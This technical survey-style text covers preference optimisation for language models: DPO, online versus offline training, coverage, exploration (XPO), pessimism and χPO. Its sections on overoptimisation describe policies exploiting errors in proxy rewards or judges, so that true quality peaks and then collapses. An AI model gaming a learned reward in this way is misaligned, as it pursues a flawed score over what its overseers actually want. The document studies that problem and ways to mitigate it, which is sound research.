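An offline guarantee can be good even when the data doesn't include every response. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) uses a weaker condition that accounts for generalisation. For every reward function the model can represent, the average squared error under a target policy π⋆ must be at most C times the average on the data. The data can then cover a response that nobody labelled, if labels on similar responses determine its reward.

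The target π⋆ is the policy that best fits the preferences for every pair. For DPO under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the Gibbs policy. The trained policy π then satisfies

KL(π⋆ || π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + ½ exp(R) Cε/c.

Here ε is how far the loss is above its minimum, c measures the loss function's curvature, and R now limits the difference between two responses' log-ratios. A finite R rules out moving probability to a response that the reference policy never gives, so the bound is consistent with the example in which DPO fails.

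The analysis separates three choices:

- The loss affects c. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, but the logistic loss becomes flatter as the gap between implicit rewards grows. A nearly flat loss can be close to its minimum while the policy is far from π⋆.
- The normalising policy, which appears in the denominator of the log-ratio, affects which policy is the target. With the supervised model in this role, DPO aims for the usual Gibbs policy. With a uniform policy, the target no longer favours responses that the supervised model considers likely.
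- The sampling policy, which generated the labelled responses, affects C.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the logistic and squared losses by training a 770-million-parameter model on TL;DR. Quality rose at a similar rate with both losses, but with the logistic loss it peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while with the squared loss it stayed high. By the end of training, the average log-ratio difference was about 73 for the logistic loss (DPO) and 5 for the squared loss with the same normalising policy. At that point, the logistic loss had a curvature of 0.00066, compared with 2 for the squared loss.

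These measurements fit the theory's explanation, but the bound can't predict DPO's performance because its last term contains exp(73) (about 10³¹). The practical advantage was mainly stability. Both losses improved quality at a similar rate early on, so stopping DPO early would recover much of the difference. This may also help explain why an earlier comparison by Tang and colleagues found only small differences between tuned losses.

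With the squared loss, using the supervised model as the normalising policy gave slightly but consistently better results than using a uniform policy. With the logistic loss, the two choices did about equally well when compared against the supervised model.

### The gap between online and offline training

By 2024, several research groups had found that online training usually beats offline training, even when both start from the same preference data. That year, Tang and co-authors tested several explanations and concluded, according to Song and colleagues, that sampling from the current policy was essential.

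Many such comparisons changed the algorithm as well as the data, such as by comparing DPO with PPO. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* describes a more controlled experiment, again using Pythia models and TL;DR. The offline and online versions both used the DPO loss with the same settings. For the online version, a reward model trained on the same human comparisons ranked 25 new responses to each prompt, and the best and worst formed a new training pair. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each model's summaries to human-written ones.

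| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO starting from the supervised model took the same number of training steps as one pass of offline DPO, so extra training doesn't explain its lead. Fresh human feedback doesn't explain it either, because people labelled none of the new responses.

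"Fresh data" can therefore mean two things, which need different explanations. New responses with new labels from the original source of preferences add information about which responses are good. New responses labelled by a reward model trained on the old comparisons can't add such information, although they may still make training more effective.

### How fresh labels improve coverage

When the new labels are reliable, each round of training can make the next batch of data more useful. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) call this the coverage improvement principle in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*.

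Suppose the initial policy gives an excellent response with probability 0.001, and the target policy gives it with probability 0.5. The ratio of target to initial probability is 500. In a batch of 10,000 pairs sampled from the initial policy, about 20 will include the response. If training on those pairs raises the response's probability to 0.05, the ratio falls to 10, and about 975 of the next 10,000 pairs will include it. A learner that can only sample from the initial policy will keep getting about 20 per batch.

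Kim and colleagues analyse an online version of DPO that repeats three steps:

1. The current policy generates pairs of responses.
2. A labeller chooses the better response in each pair according to the true preferences.
3. DPO fits a new policy to the latest batch, with the original reference policy still in the loss.

If each batch is large enough for the initial coverage, every update provably brings the policy into a smaller region around the target, where even the worst-covered case is covered better than before. In the worst case, an offline learner needs a number of comparisons proportional to C/ε² to reach an error of ε. For online DPO, the number is the sum of two terms, one proportional to C log(1/ε) and one that doesn't depend on C.

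The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and policies whose log-ratios are linear in known features of each response. It measures coverage through these features, so the coverage coefficient can be much smaller than the largest probability ratio. The first batch must still contain enough information to start training.

Kim and colleagues trained a Pythia model on TL;DR with labels from a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. Online DPO improved over five rounds, while offline DPO, which made five passes over the first batch, stopped improving early and then got worse. In a chat experiment with Llama 3 8B Instruct, three passes of offline DPO raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 32.0% to 41.3%. Online DPO reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after its first, second and third rounds. It was ahead of offline DPO only from the second round, as the principle predicts.

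The reference policy matters in repeated training. REBEL, a regression method that compares two responses' rewards, uses the latest policy as the reference in each round, so every round adds the full reward again. Its win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. Kim and colleagues' modified version subtracts part of the reward that the policy has already learned, and its win rate was still rising in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%. The differences are small, but they fit the theory that a moving reference eventually concentrates the policy on too few responses.

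Well-chosen fixed data can help too. Kim and colleagues design a distribution of prompts and responses that makes the features as informative as possible for comparisons. Drawing half of each batch from this distribution and half from the current policy removes the dependence on the initial coverage, and the policy reaches the desired accuracy in two rounds. But the method requires solving a design problem for every prompt, and Kim and colleagues didn't test it in their experiments.

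### When the policy never tries the best response

Sampling from the current policy doesn't help if the best response almost never appears. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that online DPO can get stuck even with two possible responses. In their example, the number of rounds online DPO may need grows exponentially with 1/β, where β is the temperature. At β = 0.01, it can remain far from optimal for more than 130,000 rounds, because a low temperature makes a very rare response worth choosing but doesn't make it easier to find.

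Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO) adds a reason to try something new. In each round, the current policy generates one response, the reference policy generates another, and a labeller compares them. The next policy minimises the DPO loss on all the comparisons so far, plus

α Σ log π(ỹ|x),

where the sum runs over the responses ỹ that came from the reference policy. A larger α gives the policy a stronger push away from these familiar responses.

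This is a form of optimism, a standard exploration strategy in which a learner acts as if uncertain options are as good as the data allow. This follows from the Gibbs formula, in which a prompt's soft value equals a response's reward minus β times its log-ratio. In the three-reply example at β = 1, "No" has a reward of 0, and the Gibbs policy lowers its probability from 0.5 to 0.179, so the soft value is 1.03. A policy that lowers it to 0.05 implies a soft value of 2.30. That policy acts as if the other replies are better than they are, so it tries them more often. If they turn out to be good, the learner has found a better policy, and if not, the new labels correct the overestimate.

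Xie and colleagues give a guarantee that depends on coverability, the all-policy coefficient under the best possible data distribution instead of the reference policy. With two possible responses, a distribution that produces each response half the time has a coefficient of at most 2, however rarely the reference policy gives one of them. With 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses and no restriction on the policy, even the best distribution has a coefficient of 10⁴⁷⁰. Exploration is therefore efficient only if the policies the model can represent overlap enough for one dataset to cover them all. The bonus also makes the training objective harder to optimise.

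An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval and 27.2% on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, after three rounds of training with XPO. With the same procedure but no bonus, the model scored 27.3% and 24.9%. Xie and colleagues warn that results on both benchmarks can vary by 3 to 4 points between training runs, so the 2.1- and 2.3-point leads don't establish that the bonus helped.

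### When existing data work better

Fresh samples can also be worse than a fixed dataset. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed responses from UltraFeedback with responses from the model being trained. The same preference model labelled both. Each model went through two rounds of DPO, with every combination of the two kinds of data. The table shows the change in length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate, in percentage points, from one more round of training.

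| Model and earlier training | Fixed data | Fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, no earlier round | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, after fixed data | +0.1 | +12.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, after fresh data | +2.3 | +10.5 |
| Zephyr 7B, no earlier round | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr 7B, after fixed data | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Zephyr 7B, after fresh data | +8.5 | +5.5 |
| Phi-2 2.7B, no earlier round | +0.2 | −1.6 |
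| Phi-2 2.7B, after fixed data | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| Phi-2 2.7B, after fresh data | +1.5 | +1.3 |

In the first round, fresh data helped Llama 3 about three times as much as fixed data, but helped Zephyr only about 0.4 times as much. After training on the fixed responses, Zephyr benefited more from fresh data. Two other models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B, did better with fixed data in every comparison. The smaller differences could be due to chance, especially given the variation Xie and colleagues observed on the same benchmark, but the first-round differences for Llama 3 and Zephyr are larger than that variation.

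Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. A model that rarely produces good responses first needs diverse examples to learn what labellers prefer. Once it can produce good responses, it benefits more from high-quality comparisons near its current behaviour.

To separate the effects of these properties from the effect of which model wrote the responses, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama 3, which were better than the fixed data but less diverse. In the first round, Llama 3's responses raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own responses did. In a second round, after a first on fixed data, Llama 3's responses raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more fixed data and 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses. Quality therefore explains much of the second-round benefit, but responses from the current policy still seem to have an extra advantage.

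Coverage suggests a similar explanation. Labels on a weak model's own responses provide little information about good responses that it almost never gives. A fixed dataset may contain many of these good responses, and training on it can make them common enough for fresh sampling to work. This fits Kim and colleagues' requirement that the first batch be large enough for the initial coverage.

Sun and colleagues propose a simple test for choosing between fresh and fixed data. A preference model compares the current policy's responses with those in the dataset, and developers use fresh data if the policy's responses win more than half the time. At the start of training, the policy's responses won 62% of comparisons for Llama 3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, and the test predicted the better choice for all three. The test failed for Zephyr after a round of fresh data, when its responses won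 58% of comparisons but fixed data produced the larger gain.

### Is judging easier than writing?

Better coverage from new labels can't explain the controlled TL;DR experiment, where the reward model learned from the same comparisons as offline DPO. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* examines several other explanations and finds evidence against each as a complete account:

- Online methods may keep the policy closer to the reference. But both versions in the experiment used the same form of regularisation, and adding a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO, as HyPO does, doesn't close the whole gap.
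- Extra samples may make optimisation easier, even if they contain no new information. But generating responses to nearly three times as many prompts barely changed the win rate.
- Reward models may make better use of varied data. But when all the comparisons came from the supervised model, a round of online DPO still improved the offline DPO model.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* finds the most support for the explanation that judging a response can be easier than writing one. In a maze, for example, a reward function only has to check that a path reaches the goal without going through walls, while a policy has to pick the right direction at every position. A learner may therefore need fewer comparisons to find a good reward function than to find a good policy directly.

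Reinforcement learning then finds a policy that scores well under that reward function. The two-stage procedure effectively searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while offline DPO searches among all the policies the model can represent. With limited data, the smaller search can give a better result, even though the reward model adds no information to the comparisons.

A comparison of reward models provides some support. Models that gave a whole response one score predicted held-out preferences more accurately than models that computed the score from the log-probabilities of individual tokens, as a policy does. Both kinds started from the same supervised model and were trained on the same data. The more accurate reward models were also better at choosing the best of several sampled responses.

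This explanation is compatible with the equivalence of DPO and RLHF, which concerns only which policies are optimal. In practice, one kind of model may still learn a simple pattern more easily than the other. The explanation predicts that the advantage of two-stage training will shrink on tasks where judging a response is as hard as writing it.

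## Does the KL penalty stop a policy from exploiting errors in the learned reward?

The KL penalty only partly stops a policy from exploiting errors in the learned reward. It penalizes every departure from the reference policy, but the penalty grows slowly as responses get rarer, and a learned reward is least reliable for rare responses. Offline reinforcement learning has a more direct remedy, pessimism, which lowers each estimate according to how uncertain it is given the data.

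### Pessimism in a bandit problem

In the clinic example, treatment C had the highest estimated recovery rate because three of its four patients happened to recover. A pessimistic learner instead ranks treatments by the lower ends of their confidence intervals. For 95% confidence that all three intervals are correct, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(log(120)/(2n)) for a treatment with n patients.

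| Treatment | Patients | Estimated rate | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 69% | 7 points | 62% |
| B | 400 | 61% | 8 points | 53% |
| C | 4 | 75% | 77 points | below 0 |

The pessimistic learner chooses A. If the intervals are correct, the true rate of its choice is at least the lower bound of any other treatment, and that bound is at most twice the other treatment's margin below its true rate. So the learner falls short of A by at most twice A's margin, or 14 points. A learner that follows the estimates has a weaker guarantee, because its maximum shortfall is A's margin plus the margin of the treatment it chose. If it chose C, that maximum is 7 + 77 = 84 points.

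Pessimism therefore needs only single-policy coverage. Poor data on C prevent a strong guarantee relative to C without weakening the guarantee relative to A. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) makes the general point that an offline learner can't change its dataset's coverage and can only protect itself against the gaps.

Language model developers can't count responses the way one counts patients, because almost every response is new. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) write that perhaps the greatest barrier to using pessimism in language models is the difficulty of measuring uncertainty efficiently. The KL penalty is a tempting substitute for measuring uncertainty because it needs only the probabilities that two models give to a response.

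### Evidence of overoptimisation

Researchers usually study overoptimisation with two reward models. A large "gold" model stands in for human labellers and labels the comparisons, and a smaller proxy model is trained on those labels. The researchers then train the policy to maximise the proxy's reward and track how the gold model scores it.

In 2023, Gao and co-authors found that the gold reward rises like the square root of the KL from the starting policy, then levels off or falls. In 2024, Rafailov and co-authors found a similar rise and fall in DPO-style methods, which have no separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that the decline can begin before the end of the first pass over the data. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reviews evidence that online methods also overoptimise, but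 that offline methods degrade more.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much KL a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the gold rewards of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy knows nothing about the rest. Its gain therefore can't exceed the expected maximum of roughly 2pM random draws. Combining this with the limit that a KL budget K imposes gives

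gain ≤ σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

With p = 0.001, 30,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 2.9σ and a useful KL of about 4.1. Ten times as many comparisons raise these limits to 3.6σ and 6.4. Developers can therefore allow more KL as they collect more data, but the allowable KL grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons.

The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula's square-root-of-the-logarithm shape fitted the results with an R² of 97% to 99%. For any KL budget, Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that bring the gain within a constant factor of the limit. Using more KL than the data support is therefore wasteful but not necessarily harmful, since the harm comes from errors in the proxy.

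Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) give a recent example of such harm in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They used online DPO at β = 0.02 to train 4-billion-parameter models to write stories, with a language model judging each pair of new stories. One judge of the same size reasoned in writing before giving its verdict. The policy trained with this judge peaked at 803 on an Elo scale based on a gold model's judgements, then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would beat the later one about 85% of the time. By step 460, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the judge was ahead, at 542.

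A judge that gave only its verdict led to a higher peak of 961, although judges of this kind agreed with the gold model less often on a fixed set of stories. The comparison between the two kinds of judge may not hold for human readers, because the gold model is also a verdict-only model, trained on Reddit votes, and a follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The decline from 803 to 501 is still informative because it happened even though training used fresh responses throughout and kept the original policy as the reference.

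### What a rare response costs

Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learned reward has an average squared error of 0.0001 over the reference policy's responses. Rare responses contribute little to this average, so a response with reference probability q can have an error as large as √(0.0001/q). The table compares this error with the penalty, at β = 0.01, for a policy that always gives that response. The chi-squared divergence here is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference policy's responses.

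| Reference probability | Largest possible error | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.045 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.14 | 5,000 |

To rule out exploitation, a penalty should be at least as large as the error it protects against. The KL penalty is too small in every row, and the shortfall grows as the response gets rarer. The possible error grows with the square root of 1/q until it reaches the full range of rewards, but the KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of 1/q. The chi-squared penalty grows in proportion to 1/q, so it stays larger than the possible error.

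Raising β to 0.1 would make the KL penalty large enough in all three rows. But the penalty in the first row would then be 0.23, about seven times the possible error, so the policy would miss many improvements that the data support well.

### Four actions and a wrong reward model

Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt and four possible actions. One action is safe, with a reward of 0.5, and the reference policy chooses it half the time. Two actions are rare, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The fourth action is common and has a reward of 0.

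The learner considers only two reward models, which disagree about which rare action is the good one. With n comparisons, the reference policy picks each rare action with probability 1/(2n), or 5% for n = 10. Ten comparisons then have a 12% chance of including neither rare action. When that happens, both reward models fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one.

The table shows the resulting policies at β = 0.1. Huang and colleagues' alternative to DPO, χPO (chi-squared preference optimisation), penalises the chi-squared divergence as well as the KL.

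| Action | Reference policy | True reward | Learned reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6% | 72% |
| Good, untested | 5% | 1 | 0 | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Bad, untested | 5% | 0 | 1 | 94% | 26% |
| Bad, common | 40% | 0 | 0 | under 0.1% | 1.6% |

DPO's expected true reward is 0.03, far below the reference policy's 0.30, while χPO's is 0.36. RLHF with the same wrong reward model would do as badly as DPO, because its target is the same Gibbs policy.

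Part of this contrast comes from using the same β for penalties of different strengths. With the best β for each, DPO reaches a true reward of about 0.34 (near β = 0.55) and χPO reaches about 0.37 (near β = 0.15). With ten comparisons, tuning β for each method removes most of the difference.

The theoretical case for χPO concerns how performance improves as the dataset size n grows. Huang and colleagues add a second prompt on which the safe action is only slightly better than the others. A β large enough to prevent the mistake on the first prompt then keeps DPO from learning the small difference on the second. With a probability that doesn't shrink as n grows, DPO falls short of always choosing the safe action by at least a constant times 1/log n, whatever the value of β. χPO's shortfall is at most proportional to 1/√n. Halving a shortfall of 1/√n requires four times as much data, but halving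 one of 1/log n requires squaring the dataset size.

### From DPO to χPO

DPO's substitution fails for a pure chi-squared penalty, because the optimal policy can give a response zero probability. Huang and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty, which keeps every probability above zero. For u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the combined penalty uses

f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u log u.

Its derivative is u + log u, which Huang and colleagues call the link function and write as φ(u). The optimal policy therefore satisfies

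r(x, y) = β φ(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels as it does in DPO. With u_w for the chosen response's ratio and u_l for the rejected one's, the χPO loss is

−E[log σ(β φ(u_w) − β φ(u_l))].

The only other change is to clip the difference inside σ to the range from −2R to 2R, where true rewards lie between 0 and R.

χPO behaves like DPO when a response becomes much less likely than under the reference policy, because log u dominates, but u dominates when a response becomes much more likely. If a response's probability rises to ten times its value under the reference policy, its implicit reward rises by 2.3β in DPO and by 11.3β in χPO, so χPO can fit the same preference with a much smaller change in the policy.

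### How large the probability ratios can get

The Gibbs policy multiplies a response's probability under the reference policy by exp((r − soft value)/β). This factor can approach exp(R/β), because the soft value can be close to 0 while the response's reward is R.

Under the mixed penalty, the limit is 1 + R/β. The ratios average to 1 over the reference policy's responses, so at least one response has a ratio of 1 or less, and its φ(u) is at most 1. No other response's reward is more than R higher, so φ(u) is at most 1 + R/β for every response. When u is above 1, the log term in φ(u) is positive, so u is less than 1 + R/β.

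With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 and 11. In the earlier example of a mistaken reward of 2 for one response in a million, the mixed penalty would keep that response's probability to at most 21 in a million, compared with 99.8% under the Gibbs policy.

The same limit would apply if the reward of 2 were correct. χPO gives up excellent responses that the reference policy almost never produces, because the data provide no reliable way to distinguish them from responses whose rewards are overestimated.

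### The single-policy guarantee

Huang and colleagues measure coverage by C(π), the average of π/π_ref over the responses of π. This can be much smaller than the largest ratio. They then compare χPO's policy π̂ with any other policy π_c. Leaving out constants, they prove that with high probability

J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ √(C(π_c) ε) + β C(π_c) + ε/β.

Here J is the expected true reward without the penalty, and ε is the average squared error in the learned reward differences, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Setting β = √(ε/C(π_c)) makes all three terms equal to √(C(π_c) ε). The number of comparisons needed for a given shortfall therefore depends on how well the data cover π_c, not on how well they cover the policies χPO might have chosen.

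The proof works by letting the penalty cancel the policy's own reward error:

1. π̂ is the exact maximiser of its implicit reward minus the mixed penalty, so it scores at least as well as π_c on that measure.
2. The shortfall in true reward is therefore at most the reward error and penalty of π_c, plus the reward error of π̂ minus the penalty of π̂.
3. The reward error of a policy π is at most √(C(π) ε), and the mixed penalty is at least about β C(π). For π̂, this leaves √(C(π̂) ε) − β C(π̂), which can't exceed ε/(4β) however large C(π̂) is.

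With a KL penalty, the third step fails. C(π̂) can grow exponentially with the KL, so the error can outgrow the penalty.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- Both responses in each labelled pair come from the reference policy, and labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The policy class contains the optimal policy under the mixed penalty.
- Differences between implicit rewards never exceed some limit V.
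- Training finds the policy in the class that fits the labels best.

The omitted constants include V exp(2R), which is large when labellers have strong preferences. The exponential factor is about 7 for R = 1 and 22,000 for R = 5. The best β also depends on C(π_c), which developers don't know. A β proportional to 1/√n works for every comparison policy, but the bound then grows with C(π_c) instead of its square root.

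In practice, the first condition may be the hardest to meet, since other models often write the labelled responses.

### Results on summarisation

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the TL;DR summarisation data, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o compared the models' summaries with those in the supervised dataset. The table gives average win rates over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
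|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference between DPO and χPO is within the variation between runs after one pass at β = 0.05, a standard setting for DPO. χPO does better when the settings are bad. After four passes at β = 0.005, DPO's summaries almost never win, while χPO's still win about half the time. Overtraining can still hurt χPO, whose win rate dropped to 48.0% after four passes at β = 0.05.

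The experiment also tests the theory only loosely. To make training more stable, Huang and colleagues replaced the ratio u in the link function with a power of u, changed the weight on log u, and searched over both settings. Their reported settings suggest that five of the six χPO results used the fourth root of the ratio, which penalises large ratios less than chi-squared does. DPO was the only baseline and had no comparable extra settings, so the results don't show whether χPO does better than IPO or DPO with early stopping.

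### Does a supervised loss give the same protection?

A simpler proposal is to add an ordinary supervised loss to DPO. This loss rewards the policy for giving high probability to the reference policy's responses. Three groups, led by Liu, Cen and Fisch, proposed versions of this in 2024, with guarantees that assume single-policy coverage.

The loss comes from a pessimistic rule that scores each policy under the worst reward function that still fits the labels, then chooses the policy with the highest score. This rule is hard to apply to a language model because it requires searching over rewards for every candidate policy. The proposed method reverses the order and first finds the best policy for each reward, which is the Gibbs policy π*. Its score exceeds the reference policy's by β KL(π_ref || π*). Choosing the worst reward then means making this forward KL small, or equivalently, raising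 the average log-probability of the reference policy's responses under π*.

Reversing the order gives the same answer if the class of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The class of rewards a neural network can represent is not convex in general.

In the four-action example, suppose the comparisons again include neither rare action. The two reward models fit the labels equally well, and their Gibbs policies have the same supervised loss because the reference policy gives the two rare actions equal probability. Adding this loss at any weight therefore can't distinguish the two models, so the learner may still put 94% of its probability on the bad action.

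If the class also contained the average of the two reward models, the supervised loss would select it. The average gives both rare actions a reward of 0.5. At β = 0.1, its Gibbs policy chooses the safe action 83% of the time and each rare action about 8% of the time. Huang and colleagues use the two-prompt version of the example to prove that, without convexity, DPO with a supervised loss can fall short by a constant amount when β is small and by at least a constant times 1/log n when β is larger.

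This worst case, with only two reward models and an unlucky choice between them, shows that the guarantee needs convexity, but it doesn't show that the supervised loss is useless in practice. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, the developers of Llama added a similar term to stabilise training and keep the chosen responses likely.

### Why chosen responses can become less likely

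During DPO training, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses often both fall. The loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between their log-ratios. The lost probability goes to other responses, and whether that helps or hurts depends on which responses gain it.

Suppose a reward model scores answers only by how many sources they cite. The rejected answer cites none, the chosen answer cites one and an unlabelled answer cites three. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. If labellers prefer the answer with one source 73% of the time, the model learns a reward of 1 per source. At β = 0.5, DPO lowers the probability of the rejected answer to 1% and the chosen answer to 8%, and raises that of the unlabelled answer to 91%.

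If the unlabelled answer's true reward is 3, this extrapolation is useful and raises the expected reward from 0.75 to 2.8. If the answer's sources are irrelevant and its true reward is 0, the extrapolation is mistaken and lowers the expected reward from 0.45 to 0.08. The loss and the two falling probabilities are the same in both cases.

Huang and colleagues interpret the pattern as mistaken extrapolation. In their example, DPO lowers the probability of the safe action from 50% to 6% and that of the common bad action from 40% to almost zero, and shifts the lost probability to an untested action. χPO raises the safe action's probability to 72%. They attribute DPO's behaviour to the restricted class of reward models, which forces conclusions about actions outside the data.

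Their example shows that mistaken extrapolation can cause the pattern, but not that it usually does. To find out, developers would have to sample from the trained policy and get new labels for the responses that became more likely. Some methods act on the probabilities directly without answering this question. DPO-Positive, for example, penalises the policy when a chosen response becomes less likely, which limits both mistaken and useful extrapolation.

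### Preferences that no single reward can explain

The guarantee for χPO assumes that every response has a single reward, which rules out cyclic preferences. Without that assumption, a common goal is the minimax winner, the policy with the best win rate against its toughest opponent. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage isn't enough to find it, even with unlimited offline data.

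A simple case shows the difficulty. The reference policy gives A and B half the time each and never gives C, and labellers are evenly split between A and B. There are two possibilities:

- C always beats A and ties with B, so B is a minimax winner.
- C always beats B and ties with A, so A is a minimax winner.

Both winners have a coverage coefficient of only 2, but the data look the same in both cases. A learner that picks A or B with equal probability loses to C 75% of the time in each case, and any other mixture of the two does worse in one of them. This couldn't happen if a single reward determined the preferences, because if A and B each beat the other half the time, C would have the same chance against each.

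Huang and colleagues prove that for any algorithm and any number of comparisons, in at least one of two such problems, some opponent beats the learned policy at least 53% of the time on average. They also give an iterative version of χPO with a guarantee that holds under a stronger condition: for every policy the learner might choose, the data cover a nearly best opponent. This condition is still weaker than all-policy coverage.

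### Pessimism when generating responses

Pessimism can also help without changing the model's weights. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that the bound on its shortfall has one part that shrinks roughly as C/N, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response, and another that grows as √(Nε), because a larger sample is also more likely to contain an overrated one. Their alternative samples from the reference policy and accepts a response with a probability proportional to how far its learned reward exceeds a threshold, which approximates the optimal policy under a pure chi-squared penalty. Its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N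 grew, while the alternative's held steady. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) combines the learned reward with a separate pessimism score and reports the best results on the same problems when the pessimism score has 60% to 80% of the weight. All of these methods still need a reference policy that sometimes produces good responses, as *Best-of-Tails* (2026) points out. Earlier theory takes the reward model's accuracy as given. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, instead ask when a learner can find good responses using only labelled samples, and answer this for rewards that are either 0 or 1.

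## How many samples does the regularised goal need?

Optimising the regularised goal can take far fewer samples than maximising reward alone, if the KL penalty is strong enough. An offline learner generally needs four times as much data to halve its shortfall in expected reward. If the goal is reward minus β times the KL divergence, twice as much data can be enough to halve the shortfall in that penalised score, though reward itself may not improve as fast.

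### Why the loss grows with the square of the error

By the earlier loss formula, any policy π falls short of the best regularised score by β KL(π || π*), where π* is the Gibbs policy for the true reward. Suppose a learner estimates the reward with error e(y) = r̂(y) − r(y) and adopts the Gibbs policy π̂ for its estimate. If the errors are small compared with β, expanding the KL divergence gives

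J(π*) − J(π̂) ≈ Var(e) / (2β),

where the variance is over responses from π*. There is no first-order term because π* is at the peak of J, where small changes in the policy cost very little.

In the three-reply example at β = 1, overestimating the reward of "Yes, now" by 0.1 causes a loss of 0.0012. Overestimating it by 0.2 causes a loss of 0.0049, about four times as much. The average squared error of an estimate typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n samples, so the loss does too.

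A learner that maximises reward alone lacks this protection. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses with equal probability, their true rewards differ by Δ, and the learner gets the sign of that difference wrong. If it always gives the response that looks better, it loses Δ in reward. If it adopts the Gibbs policy instead, it still sometimes gives the better response, and its loss in regularised score is Δ tanh(Δ/(2β)).

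| Reward gap Δ | Loss without a penalty | Loss at β = 0.1 | Loss at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.0050 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.0012 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |

Telling apart two rewards that differ by Δ takes about 1/Δ² samples. Without a penalty, the learner must detect gaps as small as ε to bring its loss down to ε, which takes about 1/ε² samples. With a penalty, a gap Δ much smaller than β adds only about Δ²/(2β) to the loss, so the learner only has to detect gaps of about √(2βε), which takes about 1/(2βε) samples. When the gap is much larger than β, the Gibbs policy nearly always gives the response that looks better, so the loss is close to Δ, as it is without a penalty.

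### The one-step rate

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) gave the first guarantee of this kind for KL-regularised bandits, using a two-stage sampling scheme and a reference policy with good coverage. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, settled the rate for problems with finitely many prompts and responses, up to logarithmic factors. Liu writes it as

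n ≈ KC / (ε max{ε, β}).

The symbols mean the following:

- n is the number of recorded responses, each with a noisy reward.
- K is the number of prompt–response pairs.
- C is the coverage coefficient of π* for data from the reference policy.
- ε is the shortfall in regularised score that the developer will accept.
- β is the temperature, with true rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

With KC = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the formula gives 1,000 / (0.01 × 0.1), or one million samples. Without the regularised goal, the formula is KC/ε², which gives ten million. Both figures ignore constants, so they show how the requirement scales but don't estimate how much data a real project needs.

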